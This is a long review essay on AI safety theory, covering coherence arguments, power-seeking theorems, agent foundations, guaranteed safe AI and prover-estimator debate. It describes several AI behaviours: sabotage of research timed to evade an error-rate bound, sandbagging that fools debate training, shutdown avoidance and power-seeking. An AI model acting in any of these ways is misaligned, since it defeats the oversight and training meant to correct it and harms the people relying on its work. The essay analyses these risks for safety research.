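The main gap concerns *completeness*, the axiom that an agent faced with any two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose a woman cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still cannot choose when a dollar is added to the egg. If she were exactly indifferent between the egg and the album, she would prefer the egg with the dollar, so her preferences are incomplete. A trader might try to exploit this by offering her the album for the egg and dollar, then the egg alone for the album, which would leave her a dollar poorer. She can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Thornley shows that if her preferences are transitive and she knows which trades are coming, this policy never forces her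 to act against a preference. An AI could follow the same policy, so the threat of exploitation gives little reason to expect that capable AIs will have complete preferences.

One critic challenged Thornley to describe a realistic case in which a powerful and economically useful AI has incomplete preferences without seeming stupid. Thornley answered that he was working on it. He did not dispute the weaker claim that some theorems are relevant to whether agents are coherent.

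Shah's claim that every agent maximises some utility function is compatible with Thornley's claim that some agents do not, because they mean utility over different things. Shah's claim is trivially true if the outcomes are whole histories. If they are ordinary things such as eggs and albums, it has content, but nobody has proved that capable agents must conform to it. The coherence arguments probably seemed so convincing because people switched between the two readings without noticing.

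An obvious repair is to allow only utility functions that depend on the state of the world, and not on what the agent did to reach it. Shah's construction then stops working. A robot that paces endlessly between two rooms could be maximising such a function only if it valued both rooms equally. If pacing used up anything it valued, no function of this kind would explain the behaviour. A different restriction, based on physical limits, still allows the useless robot. A completely arbitrary rule for responding to 300 yes-or-no observations would need a table of 2³⁰⁰ entries, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real machines must therefore follow fairly compact rules, but "always twitch left" is one of them.

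Training offers a better reason to expect AI to have goals. If developers grade an AI on its results, training will tend to remove any habit of running in circles. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that coherence, combined with an agent's actual preferences and beliefs, constrains what the agent does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly argues that any behaviour is consistent with coherence, but that there is still some pressure towards coherence.

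Shah does not deny any of this, and thinks people probably will build goal-directed agents. He objects only to presenting that forecast as a theorem. The reasons given for expecting an AI to have preferences about states of the world are facts about what customers want or how companies train models, and these facts already imply goal-directed behaviour without the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Shah seems right about this. The restricted claim is informative, but most of the information comes from an assumption about the AI's motives.

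### Nothing from nothing

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, turns this into a general thesis. Many authors present the argument that AI will seek power as needing few substantive assumptions about what AI systems are like or what they want. Under the heading "Nothing from nothing", Thorstad, a philosopher, contends that the argument cannot proceed without assumptions about an AI's architecture, capacity to learn and training environment. He extends a result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow and supports the thesis with technical objections to the power-seeking theorems.

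Thorstad's informal case separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The argument for catastrophe depends on a much stronger claim, that many agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The weakest claim is easy to defend because it leaves out the other things an agent cares about, but those determine how far the agent would go to gain power.

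Thorstad also gives an example in which the type of system matters. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and induces tumours in every living person to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was far from the best available, and it refused, explaining that a cure was meant to save lives. He argues that an AI that has learned from a vast amount of human writing need not take an instruction as literally as Russell's story requires. This is weak evidence about behaviour, since a model can describe the right action and then not take it, but the example makes it hard to believe that the argument could work equally well for every kind of AI.

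A theory that assumes nothing can't reach a substantive conclusion, but an assumption can be substantive without describing an architecture. For example, the world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes a great deal about an agent's competence.

Defenders of the power-seeking argument can add an assumption of this sort. One alignment researcher divides the argument into two parts. The first is that the AI will care about future outcomes, for some reason still to be filled in. The second is that a highly capable agent that cares about outcomes will gather resources and protect itself. The second part is not enough on its own, because an agent that only wanted to act at random, without any planning, could satisfy that desire perfectly and threaten nobody. The researcher fills the gap in the first part with facts about training. Companies now use reinforcement learning with verifiable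 rewards, which selects directly for getting results, since a model gets a reward when an automatic check confirms that its answer is correct or its program runs.

Under this reply, Thorstad's general point still holds, but the missing assumption may be easy to obtain. The assumption concerns a widely used training method and would still apply if companies replaced the transformer with something else. It is not enough to establish the conclusion about catastrophe, since an AI can care about both outcomes and the people affected.

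The principle also applies to reassuring arguments, since minimal assumptions cannot show that an AI will not seek power. Thorstad thinks the unprecedented international concern about AI needs a correspondingly strong argument, partly because the same effort could go to global health, poverty or climate change. That standard is reasonable for someone dividing up a charitable budget. But a regulator deciding whether to require one more test before a release could reasonably accept a weaker argument, because an unnecessary test does far less harm than a missed danger.

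### Building two levels up

Another version of the objection accepts that theories of agency may be true and informative, but doubts that anyone could use them to build anything. It grew out of a debate about *realism about rationality*, a phrase the AI researcher Richard Ngo introduced in September 2018 for "a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists use it in exact calculations. Fitness is also useful to biologists, but it depends on the organism, its surroundings and the period in question, and they do not expect an equally simple formula for it. Ngo thought many people in AI safety wrongly expected intelligence to resemble momentum.

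*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki entry on the debate, records that the participants could not agree even on what they disagreed about. It sets out Shah's contribution as three premises:

1. It is very hard to use a relatively imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
2. Real AI systems with general intelligence are two or more levels above mathematical theories of *embedded rationality*, which describe reasoning by an agent that is itself part of the world.
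3. Those theories will always be relatively imprecise.

If all three are true, these theories will be of little use to anyone building such a system.

Computers are built in levels. Engineers make logic gates from transistors, machine instructions from gates, and programs from instructions. A programmer can ignore the transistors because the levels below almost never fail. If each gate made an error once in a thousand operations, a calculation of 1,000 operations would finish without an error only 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the error rate were one in a trillion, a calculation of a million operations would succeed 99.9999% of the time. Rough theories can still be useful one level up. Nobody could use the theory of selection to specify a cow's liver, but a farmer can use it to decide which cows to breed.

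In a discussion of Shah's post on coherence, general theory suggested what to worry about, but the remedy came from knowing the details. One reader observed that chess programs had become superhuman without ever trying to shut down other programs on the same computer to get more memory, as theories of goal-directed AI might suggest they would. Another described how it could happen. A program that explores many moves at once might use up all the memory, so that the operating system kills other programs to free some. The chess program would then search further and win more games, so training would reinforce the behaviour, even though the program had no information about the others. The first reader replied that this story depends on how operating systems manage memory, which no theorem about utility maximisers mentions, and that a programmer could prevent the problem by capping the program's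 memory.

Defenders reject different premises. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long a centre of agent foundations, accepted that Shah had identified the crux and probably rejects the third premise. Demski distinguishes between building an agent from the ground up with an exact theory and predicting roughly what an existing system will do. He thinks learning to build such an agent would help with prediction, even if the predictions stayed rough.

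The entry suggests that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, would instead reject the first premise. On this account, MIRI never needed a theory exact enough to support many layers of abstraction. It hoped that a basic understanding of, say, counterfactual reasoning would help researchers with many kinds of failure at once, much as Bayesian probability helps people understand why machine-learning methods work even when the methods do not follow it exactly. If so, Shah's argument does not apply to them, but they are defending something more modest than a design, and it is harder to tell whether the theory has succeeded.

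The entry also suggests a fourth premise, that even an exact theory may be hard to apply to systems built without it. This premise seems the most damaging, and it would undermine Demski's hope even if he is right about the third. It also fits current language models, which companies train without using any theory of agency.

Thermodynamics partly answers this objection. Carnot's limit applies to an engine as a whole, so nobody has to reason up from its valves and pistons. Shah's argument is about building, so it has much less force against a theorem that applies to a whole system.

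In the wider debate about realism, an early defender compared the view to the belief that planets must follow some simple curve. He argued that the astronomers who began with circles were wrong but their successors found the answer, while people who expected no rule had nothing to work on. Ngo replied that planetary motion is unusually easy to formalise, and that someone studying what makes people happy or companies succeed would learn more from experiments than from elegant equations. In 2025, in the discussion of Altair's essay on agent foundations, Ngo wrote that he had changed his mind dramatically. He now more or less endorsed the view he had once criticised, and thought people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He gave no detailed argument there, so his change of mind is not much evidence for realism, but it shows that the question remains unsettled.

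### Theories that language models left unchanged

The critic who told Altair that computation might be a lucky exception made the bluntest version of the objection in comments from 2024 and 2025. The critic, whose account no longer exists, does not work in AI safety. They noticed that several research programmes, including Wentworth's and Altair's, seemed to have the same content after large language models arrived as before, and thought this alone meant the programmes were almost certainly not useful in practice.

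The argument behind this objection is better than it first sounds. For every mathematical model that captures something important about a complicated system, vastly more look similar and fail, and researchers can tell them apart only by checking them against the world. In the comments on Altair's essay, the critic pointed out that theorists of agency can already check their theories against humans and language models. If a theory applies to either, they can test it. If it applies to neither, it is hard to see why it should apply to the first very powerful AI, which may well be just as messy. The critic wanted a theory that could identify the respects in which a given system does and does not behave like an agent.

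A speaker who surveyed the field for a university audience in Tokyo made a similar complaint, asking whether ChatGPT uses any of the decision procedures that theorists have proposed and how Google's model Gemini updates its beliefs. The speaker would have been happy with any answer, and wondered why so few people were trying to find out.

Altair replied that the critic had read too much into his remarks about experiments. He meant that he currently had no use for running PyTorch, a software library for training neural networks, not that his work had no contact with reality. He said he worried constantly about whether his assumptions matched the world, but he had nothing to test because he did not yet have a theory that made strong claims. He had been working on one for a little over three years and would not be surprised if it took a few more. Another reader compared agent foundations to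 string theory, which physicists have struggled to test. Altair answered that he wanted a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

This is a fair answer to the charge of indifference. But if a theory makes no strong claims, the arrival of language models could not have refuted it, so its survival is no sign of durability. The research programme has lasted so far, but it has not yet produced a theory.

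The critic's charge also goes too far, since a correct general theorem should not change when a new kind of machine appears. A better test is whether the theory yields a claim about the new machine that could turn out to be false. For example, Cole Wyeth, a researcher who joined the discussion, had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting sequences drawn from the universal distribution, the prior that AIXI uses, after seeing only the start of a sequence and with no extra training. He reported that they are. Wyeth called the link to theory very loose, and perhaps any strong predictor of text would have done well. Still, the idea for the experiment came from a much older theory, and the experiment could have failed.

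Language models also make definitions necessary. A researcher who replied to the critic in the earlier discussion gave the example of testing whether a model is being deceptive. Researchers might find activity inside the network that appears whenever the model writes about deceiving people, but the same activity might appear when the model is only thinking about another person's lies. To interpret the measurement, they need an account of what deception is, and more measurements of the same kind will not provide one.

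By 2026 "agent foundations needs more empirical grounding" had become a common compromise. That June, *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, by the pseudonymous writer Fernand0, argued that the demand is meaningless. If there is a self-contained theory of agency, like the theory of computability, it consists of concepts and proofs and needs no experiments, just as building a computer uses computability theory but does not add to it. If there is no such theory, researchers should abandon the confused idea and direct their experiments at whatever is left.

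*Bunk in AF*, another post in the series, explains why the compromise sounds agreeable. Its imaginary characters, Alice and Bob, both accept that agent foundations contains some bunk and that more contact with experiment would make some of that bunk more valuable. Alice believes in the field, expects a young subject to produce failures, and is happy for people to turn some of them into experimental work elsewhere. Bob thinks the whole field is a mistake and wants to save its useful parts by making them experimental. Their reasons for agreeing are incompatible, and neither accepts that the field needs more empirical grounding.

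One reader objected that a theory may not need experiments to be valid, but it can only help align the AI people actually have if it describes that AI. Fernand0 replied that such a theory would be the most satisfying outcome but might not be necessary. Theorists might learn to understand agents that are simpler and more powerful than today's, and use them to guard against more complicated ones, much as chemists can make a container for a substance they cannot fully analyse.

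Fernand0's dilemma holds for proofs but not for the choice of definitions. Euclid's theorems follow from his axioms, and no measurement could show otherwise. Yet physicists needed measurements to discover that space near the sun does not satisfy those axioms, so it made sense to ask for evidence on that point. Likewise, an experiment can show whether a particular language model fits the definitions used in a theorem about agents, though not whether the theorem follows from them. Fernand0 accepts that such work could be valuable but places it outside the field. A safety team needs the work done in either case.

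Some defenders add that no experiment can settle how a superintelligent AI will behave, because no such AI exists. In another discussion of agent foundations, a reader with some sympathy for this view replied that many kinds of superintelligence are possible, and that the kind people end up with will probably depend on what they are building now. Experiments on current models could therefore help theorists choose which agents to study. Someone answered that AI systems may themselves invent new kinds of AI, which might have little connection to what people are building now. Both predictions are assumptions about future AI, and a theorist who ignores evidence from today's models is relying on something like the second.

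## The case for strong assumptions that are stated openly

If substantive conclusions need substantive assumptions, as Thorstad argues, researchers can pick assumptions strong enough to yield a guarantee, write them down, and try to make them true. Two research programmes do this. In *guaranteed safe AI*, engineers write a mathematical model of the world in which an AI will act, and prove that the AI stays within agreed limits in that model. In *debate*, developers train two AIs to argue in front of a human judge, under rules designed to make honesty the winning strategy.

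*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) begins with the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Tests also rely on assumptions that testers don't have to state. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only on roads like those in the test. Human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. Even on the same roads, the inference is fairly weak, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of finishing the test without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure.

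Dalrymple and colleagues would like AI to follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed safe AI has three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is a program that produces a certificate others can check, showing that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The certificate may be a proof that the AI never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

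Suppose a company wants an AI to translate old software from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the old one and to lack certain kinds of security flaw. The world model covers only the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. The AI writes a translation, the verifier searches for a proof that it meets the specification, and the company uses only code that passes. If the verifier rejects a good translation, the company loses some time.

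An AI that designs DNA sequences would need a much larger world model, because the specification has to limit disease, and someone must describe how molecular structure relates to disease. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice would need a model that covers whatever people might do with the advice. The method of proof could be the same in all three cases, but the engineers have to describe more of the world correctly in each successive case.

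The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

1. The world model includes every effect that matters to the specification, and errs on the side of caution where it is inexact.
2. The specification matches what people mean by acceptable.
3. The verifier never certifies a false claim.
4. The AI can affect the world only through outputs that the verifier has approved.

If all four assumptions hold, the probability that the AI breaks the specification is no higher than stated. The third assumption is the most secure, since a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, however long it took to find. The first is the least secure wherever people are involved. The second is also doubtful, because Goodhart's law applies to specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may have to be highly accurate to withstand a capable AI.

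None of the four is about the AI's internal workings or training, so guaranteed safe AI assumes little about the AI and a great deal about its environment. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where the assumptions are hidden in the training data, to level 5, the best, where there is no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. But without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, so engineers could prove that a program never prints a password, but not that nobody comes to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest mixing the levels, with the highest rigour for something like a sensor and weaker models for society.

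### What a conditional guarantee is worth

Suppose a verifier proves that an AI will cause serious harm with probability at most one in a million if the world model is adequate, and experts are 90% confident that it is. The proof gives no information about the other 10% of cases. A cautious bound has to allow for certain harm in all of them, much as Manski's widest range allows every unreviewed interaction to be bad. Then:

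probability of harm ≤ (0.9 × 0.000001) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.1000009

The overall bound is about 10%, which is 100,000 times the figure in the proof.

| Proved bound if the assumption holds | Confidence in the assumption | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 90% | 10.00009% |
| 1 in a billion | 90% | 10.00000009% |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 1.0001% |
| 1 in a million | 99.999% | 0.0011% |

The credibility of the assumption limits the guarantee. Making the proof a thousand times stronger barely lowers the bound, while raising confidence in the assumption from 90% to 99% cuts it tenfold. To reach 99.999% confidence from experience alone, engineers would need to see roughly 300,000 comparable world models succeed without a failure.

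The real risk may be far lower than 10%, because the calculation treats harm as certain whenever the assumption fails. If a safeguard that doesn't depend on the same assumption would prevent 99% of that harm, the bound falls to about 0.1%. Suppose a car has two detectors, each of which misses one pedestrian in 1,000. Both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million if their errors are independent, but the figure could be as high as one in 1,000 if the same fog blinds both.

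Dalrymple and colleagues also give a bound for systems that act over time. If the chance that the world model goes wrong is at most ε at each step, an AI that is provably safe in the model stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 1,000, this bound is about 90% after 100 steps and keeps falling over longer runs, as it did for the computer with unreliable logic gates. They suggest deploying an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before the next. This helps only if someone corrects the model between periods, because otherwise ten runs of 100 steps have as many chances to go wrong as one run of 1,000.

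### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

The main criticism of guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can write an adequate formal model of the physical and social world. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this criticism themselves, noting that chaotic systems might make such a model impossible even in principle.

They answer in part that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less certain. This works well for a quantity engineers know only roughly, such as the friction of a wet road, but less well for an effect nobody thought to include.

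They also argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require accurate predictions. If AI can be that dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. But a verifier needs a model good enough to rule out every harmful plan, not just good enough to carry out one. The AI's own model might also be stored in its network in a form that people cannot audit.

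Finally, they point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model only makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the beliefs down, but doing so does not make them accurate enough to support a bound of one in a million. A company that claims only to have reduced a risk can rely on much rougher beliefs.

Human behaviour is the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both accurate and understandable. They would have the world model allow a set of possible behaviours for each person, and require the AI to be safe under all of them. This needs no theory of psychology, but someone still has to choose the set. No AI chemistry tutor would pass if the set included a student who uses the lessons to make poison, so designers who want to approve one have to assume that no such student exists.

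The more convincing reply is to start with narrow domains. Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in permitted places. Engineers can test the assumptions behind such devices one at a time, and a regulator can challenge one premise without rejecting the whole argument. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the world model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a backup when they diverge. The backup has to suit the setting, since switching off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway would itself be dangerous.

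Narrow domains have gaps too. Attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. This is the same problem as the forgotten channel in Wentworth's radio example.

### The British programme in 2026

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is funding an attempt to put these ideas into practice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million. Nora Ammann succeeded its first director, David Dalrymple. Under the original plan of early 2024, advanced AI would do useful work, such as balancing the electricity grid, behind a verified "gatekeeper". Success was supposed to build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only in this way.

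Dalrymple has since cancelled the strand of the plan that would have trained specialised AI to use the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that recent frontier models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, so he now expected many of the necessary skills to arrive without the programme's help. ARIA moved that strand's £18 million to the mathematical tools. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that use AI to help prove real software and hardware secure.

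ARIA says the pace of AI progress falsified one of the programme's hypotheses, that high-risk AI might not become openly available. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and will end in late 2027.

The assumptions that failed were about companies and governments. ARIA has not reported that anyone tried and failed to model an electricity grid, so the change is not evidence that modelling one is impossible. But in cybersecurity the world model can be small, and the method had already had some success there. In an earlier American military programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Writing such proofs by hand has been too laborious for large systems, but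 AI may remove that difficulty.

Ammann expects that as AI gets better at finding proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people will still have to check. For subjects such as climate and the economy, she suggests that people may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than whether it is correct. She also leaves open whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, which affects how much help with proofs people can safely accept from them.

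### Debate between AIs

Debate needs no formal model of the world, because a human judge supplies that knowledge. But it does require strong assumptions about the AIs, their training and the judge.

Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed the method in 2018. Suppose one AI writes a large change to a company's software, and a second AI objects that one function gives the wrong answer. The first traces the calculation step by step. The second disputes a step that relies on a shared library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the company uses, which a human judge can look up. The judge settles the argument without reading the rest of the code, and training rewards the winner.

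In 2020 Beth Barnes's *Debate update* reported that, in trials with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. For example, suppose a debater claims that a certain huge number is prime, when it is the product of two primes that neither debater knows. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly check that the number isn't prime, so they know one of her claims must be false, but neither can work out which. If there are ten claims in each round and six rounds, an opponent who guesses will reach the error once in a million debates.

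*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a protocol in which the second AI no longer has to find the error. The first AI, Alice, is the prover, and the second, Bob, is the estimator.

1. Alice answers a question and breaks her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
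4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge.

Each round also includes a check that Bob's new estimates agree with his previous ones, and Alice earns points if she correctly predicts the direction of a discrepancy.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither AI can tell which. Bob says that each is 90% likely to be true, but that they cannot all be true. If Alice bets that 90% is too low for one subclaim and the human then judges it, she gains 0.1 points if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is (0.9 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0. Betting the other way also earns her nothing on average. She can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is.

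An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires two further assumptions. The first is that she can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly. The second is *stability*, which means that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

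Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and we conclude that most of the studies found this. If two of the eight are overturned at random, each has a one in four chance of being overturned, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 100 essential steps is much more fragile. If one step is wrong at random, each has only a 1% chance of being the wrong one, but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AIs could give computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

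They prove that if Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it nearly as well as possible, then at equilibrium Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε is a tolerance the designers choose. Each of the two assumptions can fail on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, a ρ of 4 and an ε of 1%, Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly, but each assumption can fail on at most one question in 25,600.

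The protocol is safer than these figures suggest. If either assumption fails, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice still cannot expect to win against a good enough Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a Bob exists and needs only moderately more computation than Alice. The computation he needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 with two subclaims and over a billion with ten, so Alice must split her argument into only a few subclaims per round.

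The least secure assumption is that training will find this Bob. The proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run it. When other researchers trained language models with the protocol, on long reading questions with known answers, training failed in ways they did not think scale alone would fix. They blamed a mismatch between the incentives in the theorem and the way gradient-based training changes a model. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol to other alignment researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of how serious hidden errors are. Irving has said that most later experiments were too weak to detect the problem, so it is hard to know how often it would arise in practice.

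### From a theorem to a safety case

A theorem about a game does not show that a particular AI is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out what else a developer would have to establish. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting.

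They consider an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman AI for research and worries that it might sabotage the results. The AI works for, say, 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, then sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They keep training the AI through debate while it is in use, and accept a paper only if it passes several further debates.

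| Claim | What it assumes | State of the evidence in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the AIs to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | The AIs do not hold back good strategies | No known method of ensuring this |
| An AI that plays well is usually correct | Hidden errors do not win, arguments are stable, and judges have no serious systematic bias | A proof for the first, nothing yet for stability, and much work left on judges |
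| The error rate stays low during use | Developers retrain the AI often enough | Fairly simple to support |
| A low error rate cannot cause a disaster | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and separate runs cannot coordinate | An analysis of possible attacks, still to be done |

Buhl and colleagues regard the first claim as a major gap. An AI could avoid trying a winning strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it. For instance, Bob might never use certain good objections, and his training would then appear to have finished. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that developers can tell whether training has worked from Alice's average score, but this test also depends on Bob trying to win. If he holds back, Alice could score well with false answers.

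The fourth claim also assumes more than a low error rate. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of 50 in one run is far below one in a trillion. But an AI that wanted to sabotage the research could behave perfectly in four runs, take 50 bad actions in the fifth, and still average 1%. Without independence, the 1% average guarantees only that sabotage succeeds in at most one run in five.

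Uncertainty also accumulates across the four claims. If a developer is 90% confident in each, the probability that all four hold could be as low as 60%. To be sure that this probability is at least 90%, she would need 97.5% confidence in each.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument for safety on this basis. Their diagram of the argument contains empty boxes where they have no evidence, so critics can see which parts are unsupported. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment researchers have tended to use safety cases to justify systems that already exist, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly escapes this criticism, because Buhl and colleagues wrote it before the system existed and used it to choose research problems.

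Irving and other members of the Institute's alignment team have since helped found Resolution, a non-profit research organisation. Its researchers intend to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks as they are. They also intend to bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can, even if the assumptions never strictly hold.

### What a failed assumption leaves behind

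The damage from a failed assumption depends partly on what kind of error it causes. When stability fails in a debate, an honest Alice may lose, and developers miss a correct answer. When the human judges share a bias, training may reward a false answer that exploits it. The 10% calculation counts every failure as a catastrophe, which is reasonable for shared bias but too harsh for a failure of stability. It would make sense to design systems so that if a doubtful assumption fails, the system only becomes less useful.

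A mistaken assumption can also be easier to repair when it is written down. An early version of the prover-estimator theorem contained an error because Brown-Cohen and colleagues had defined stability incorrectly. Three of them later found the error and corrected the definition to use the overall probability of each subclaim instead of conditional probabilities.

In guaranteed safe AI, the components are separate, so engineers who discover a fault in the world model can correct it and run the same verifier again. The fault invalidates the old certificate, but the engineers can keep the specification and the software. Dalrymple and colleagues expect good specifications and verification methods to be reusable for many later AI systems at a low additional cost. ARIA's experience is a small piece of evidence for this. When AI progress led ARIA to change its plans, it dropped the specialised AI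 training and the second round of physical applications, but kept the mathematical toolkit and broadened its scope. Ammann wants the toolkit to handle many types of system, without assuming, for instance, that a system has a finite number of states or behaves predictably.

A theorem can also allow for some failure of its assumptions. The main debate theorem permits its assumptions to fail on a small fraction of questions and gives the resulting error rate. If a proof requires an assumption to hold exactly, a developer who almost meets it has no bound on the error. This is a problem for Resolution's plan to bring training close to the theorems' conditions. To get a guarantee this way, its researchers will also have to prove how quickly the conclusion weakens as the assumption begins to fail.

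## What the power-seeking theorems lose as their assumptions are weakened

Researchers have relaxed the assumptions of the power-seeking theorems in several ways, so comparing the theorems can show how much a conclusion loses when a theory assumes less. Most of the theorems build on a result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). At the time, some researchers expected intelligent machines to seek resources and power whatever their goals, while others thought this fear came from imagining machines as people.

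### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Turner and colleagues work with a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a finite list of states and actions, and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function gives each state a number. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate γ, which is between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total.

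In the main example, an agent makes one irreversible choice between shutting down, entering the left room and entering the right room. Each room has an entrance and two other spots. In the right room, the agent can stay at either spot indefinitely or move between them. In the left room, it can stay at the lower spot, but if it visits the upper one it must go straight back. Including the starting point and shutdown, the map has eight states.

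Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions:

power of state *s* = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (V*(*s*) − R(*s*))

V*(*s*) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from *s*. The definition subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

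Suppose we draw every reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets the same reward forever, so its power is the average of one draw, 1/2. At either spot in the right-hand room, an agent can choose the better of two draws, so its power is the average of the better draw, 2/3. At the lower spot on the left, its power is (2/3 + γ/2) ÷ (1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because it can collect the upper spot's reward only every other step.

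These figures depend on how we drew the rewards. To avoid this, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every set of shuffled versions, at least as many versions support it as oppose it. For example, suppose one state has a reward of 1 and the others 0, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Shutting down is best under one of the eight versions, and entering a room is best under four. The other three put the reward at the start or at an entrance, where the agent cannot stay, so it has no preference.

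The theorem compares two actions that lead to separate regions of the map. If the options in one region include a relabelled copy of the options in the other, then for most reward functions the larger region gives the agent at least as much power, and going there tends to be optimal. The right-hand room's options include such a copy of the left-hand room's. A companion result covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. These agents tend not to end up in any given state where they could stay for ever. Shutdown is such a state, and an agent that enters it can't leave, so they tend to avoid it.

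The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose a reward function makes shutdown the best choice. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of the lower-left spot, or of either spot on the right, makes going into a room better. Each version of the reward function that makes shutdown best therefore yields three that make a room better, and no two versions yield the same one. So, leaving aside ties, avoiding shutdown is best in at least three-quarters of the versions. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly, shutting down is best in about 24% of cases, the left-hand room in 29% and the right-hand room in 47%.

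The option that gives an agent more power is not always more likely to be optimal, so the link between the two is not a tautology. In another of the paper's maps, one route gives access to all three places where the agent could settle, while the other leads directly to only two of them. The first route gives more power (3/4 against 2/3). But an agent that prefers either of those two places gets there sooner by the direct route, so the direct route is optimal two times in three.

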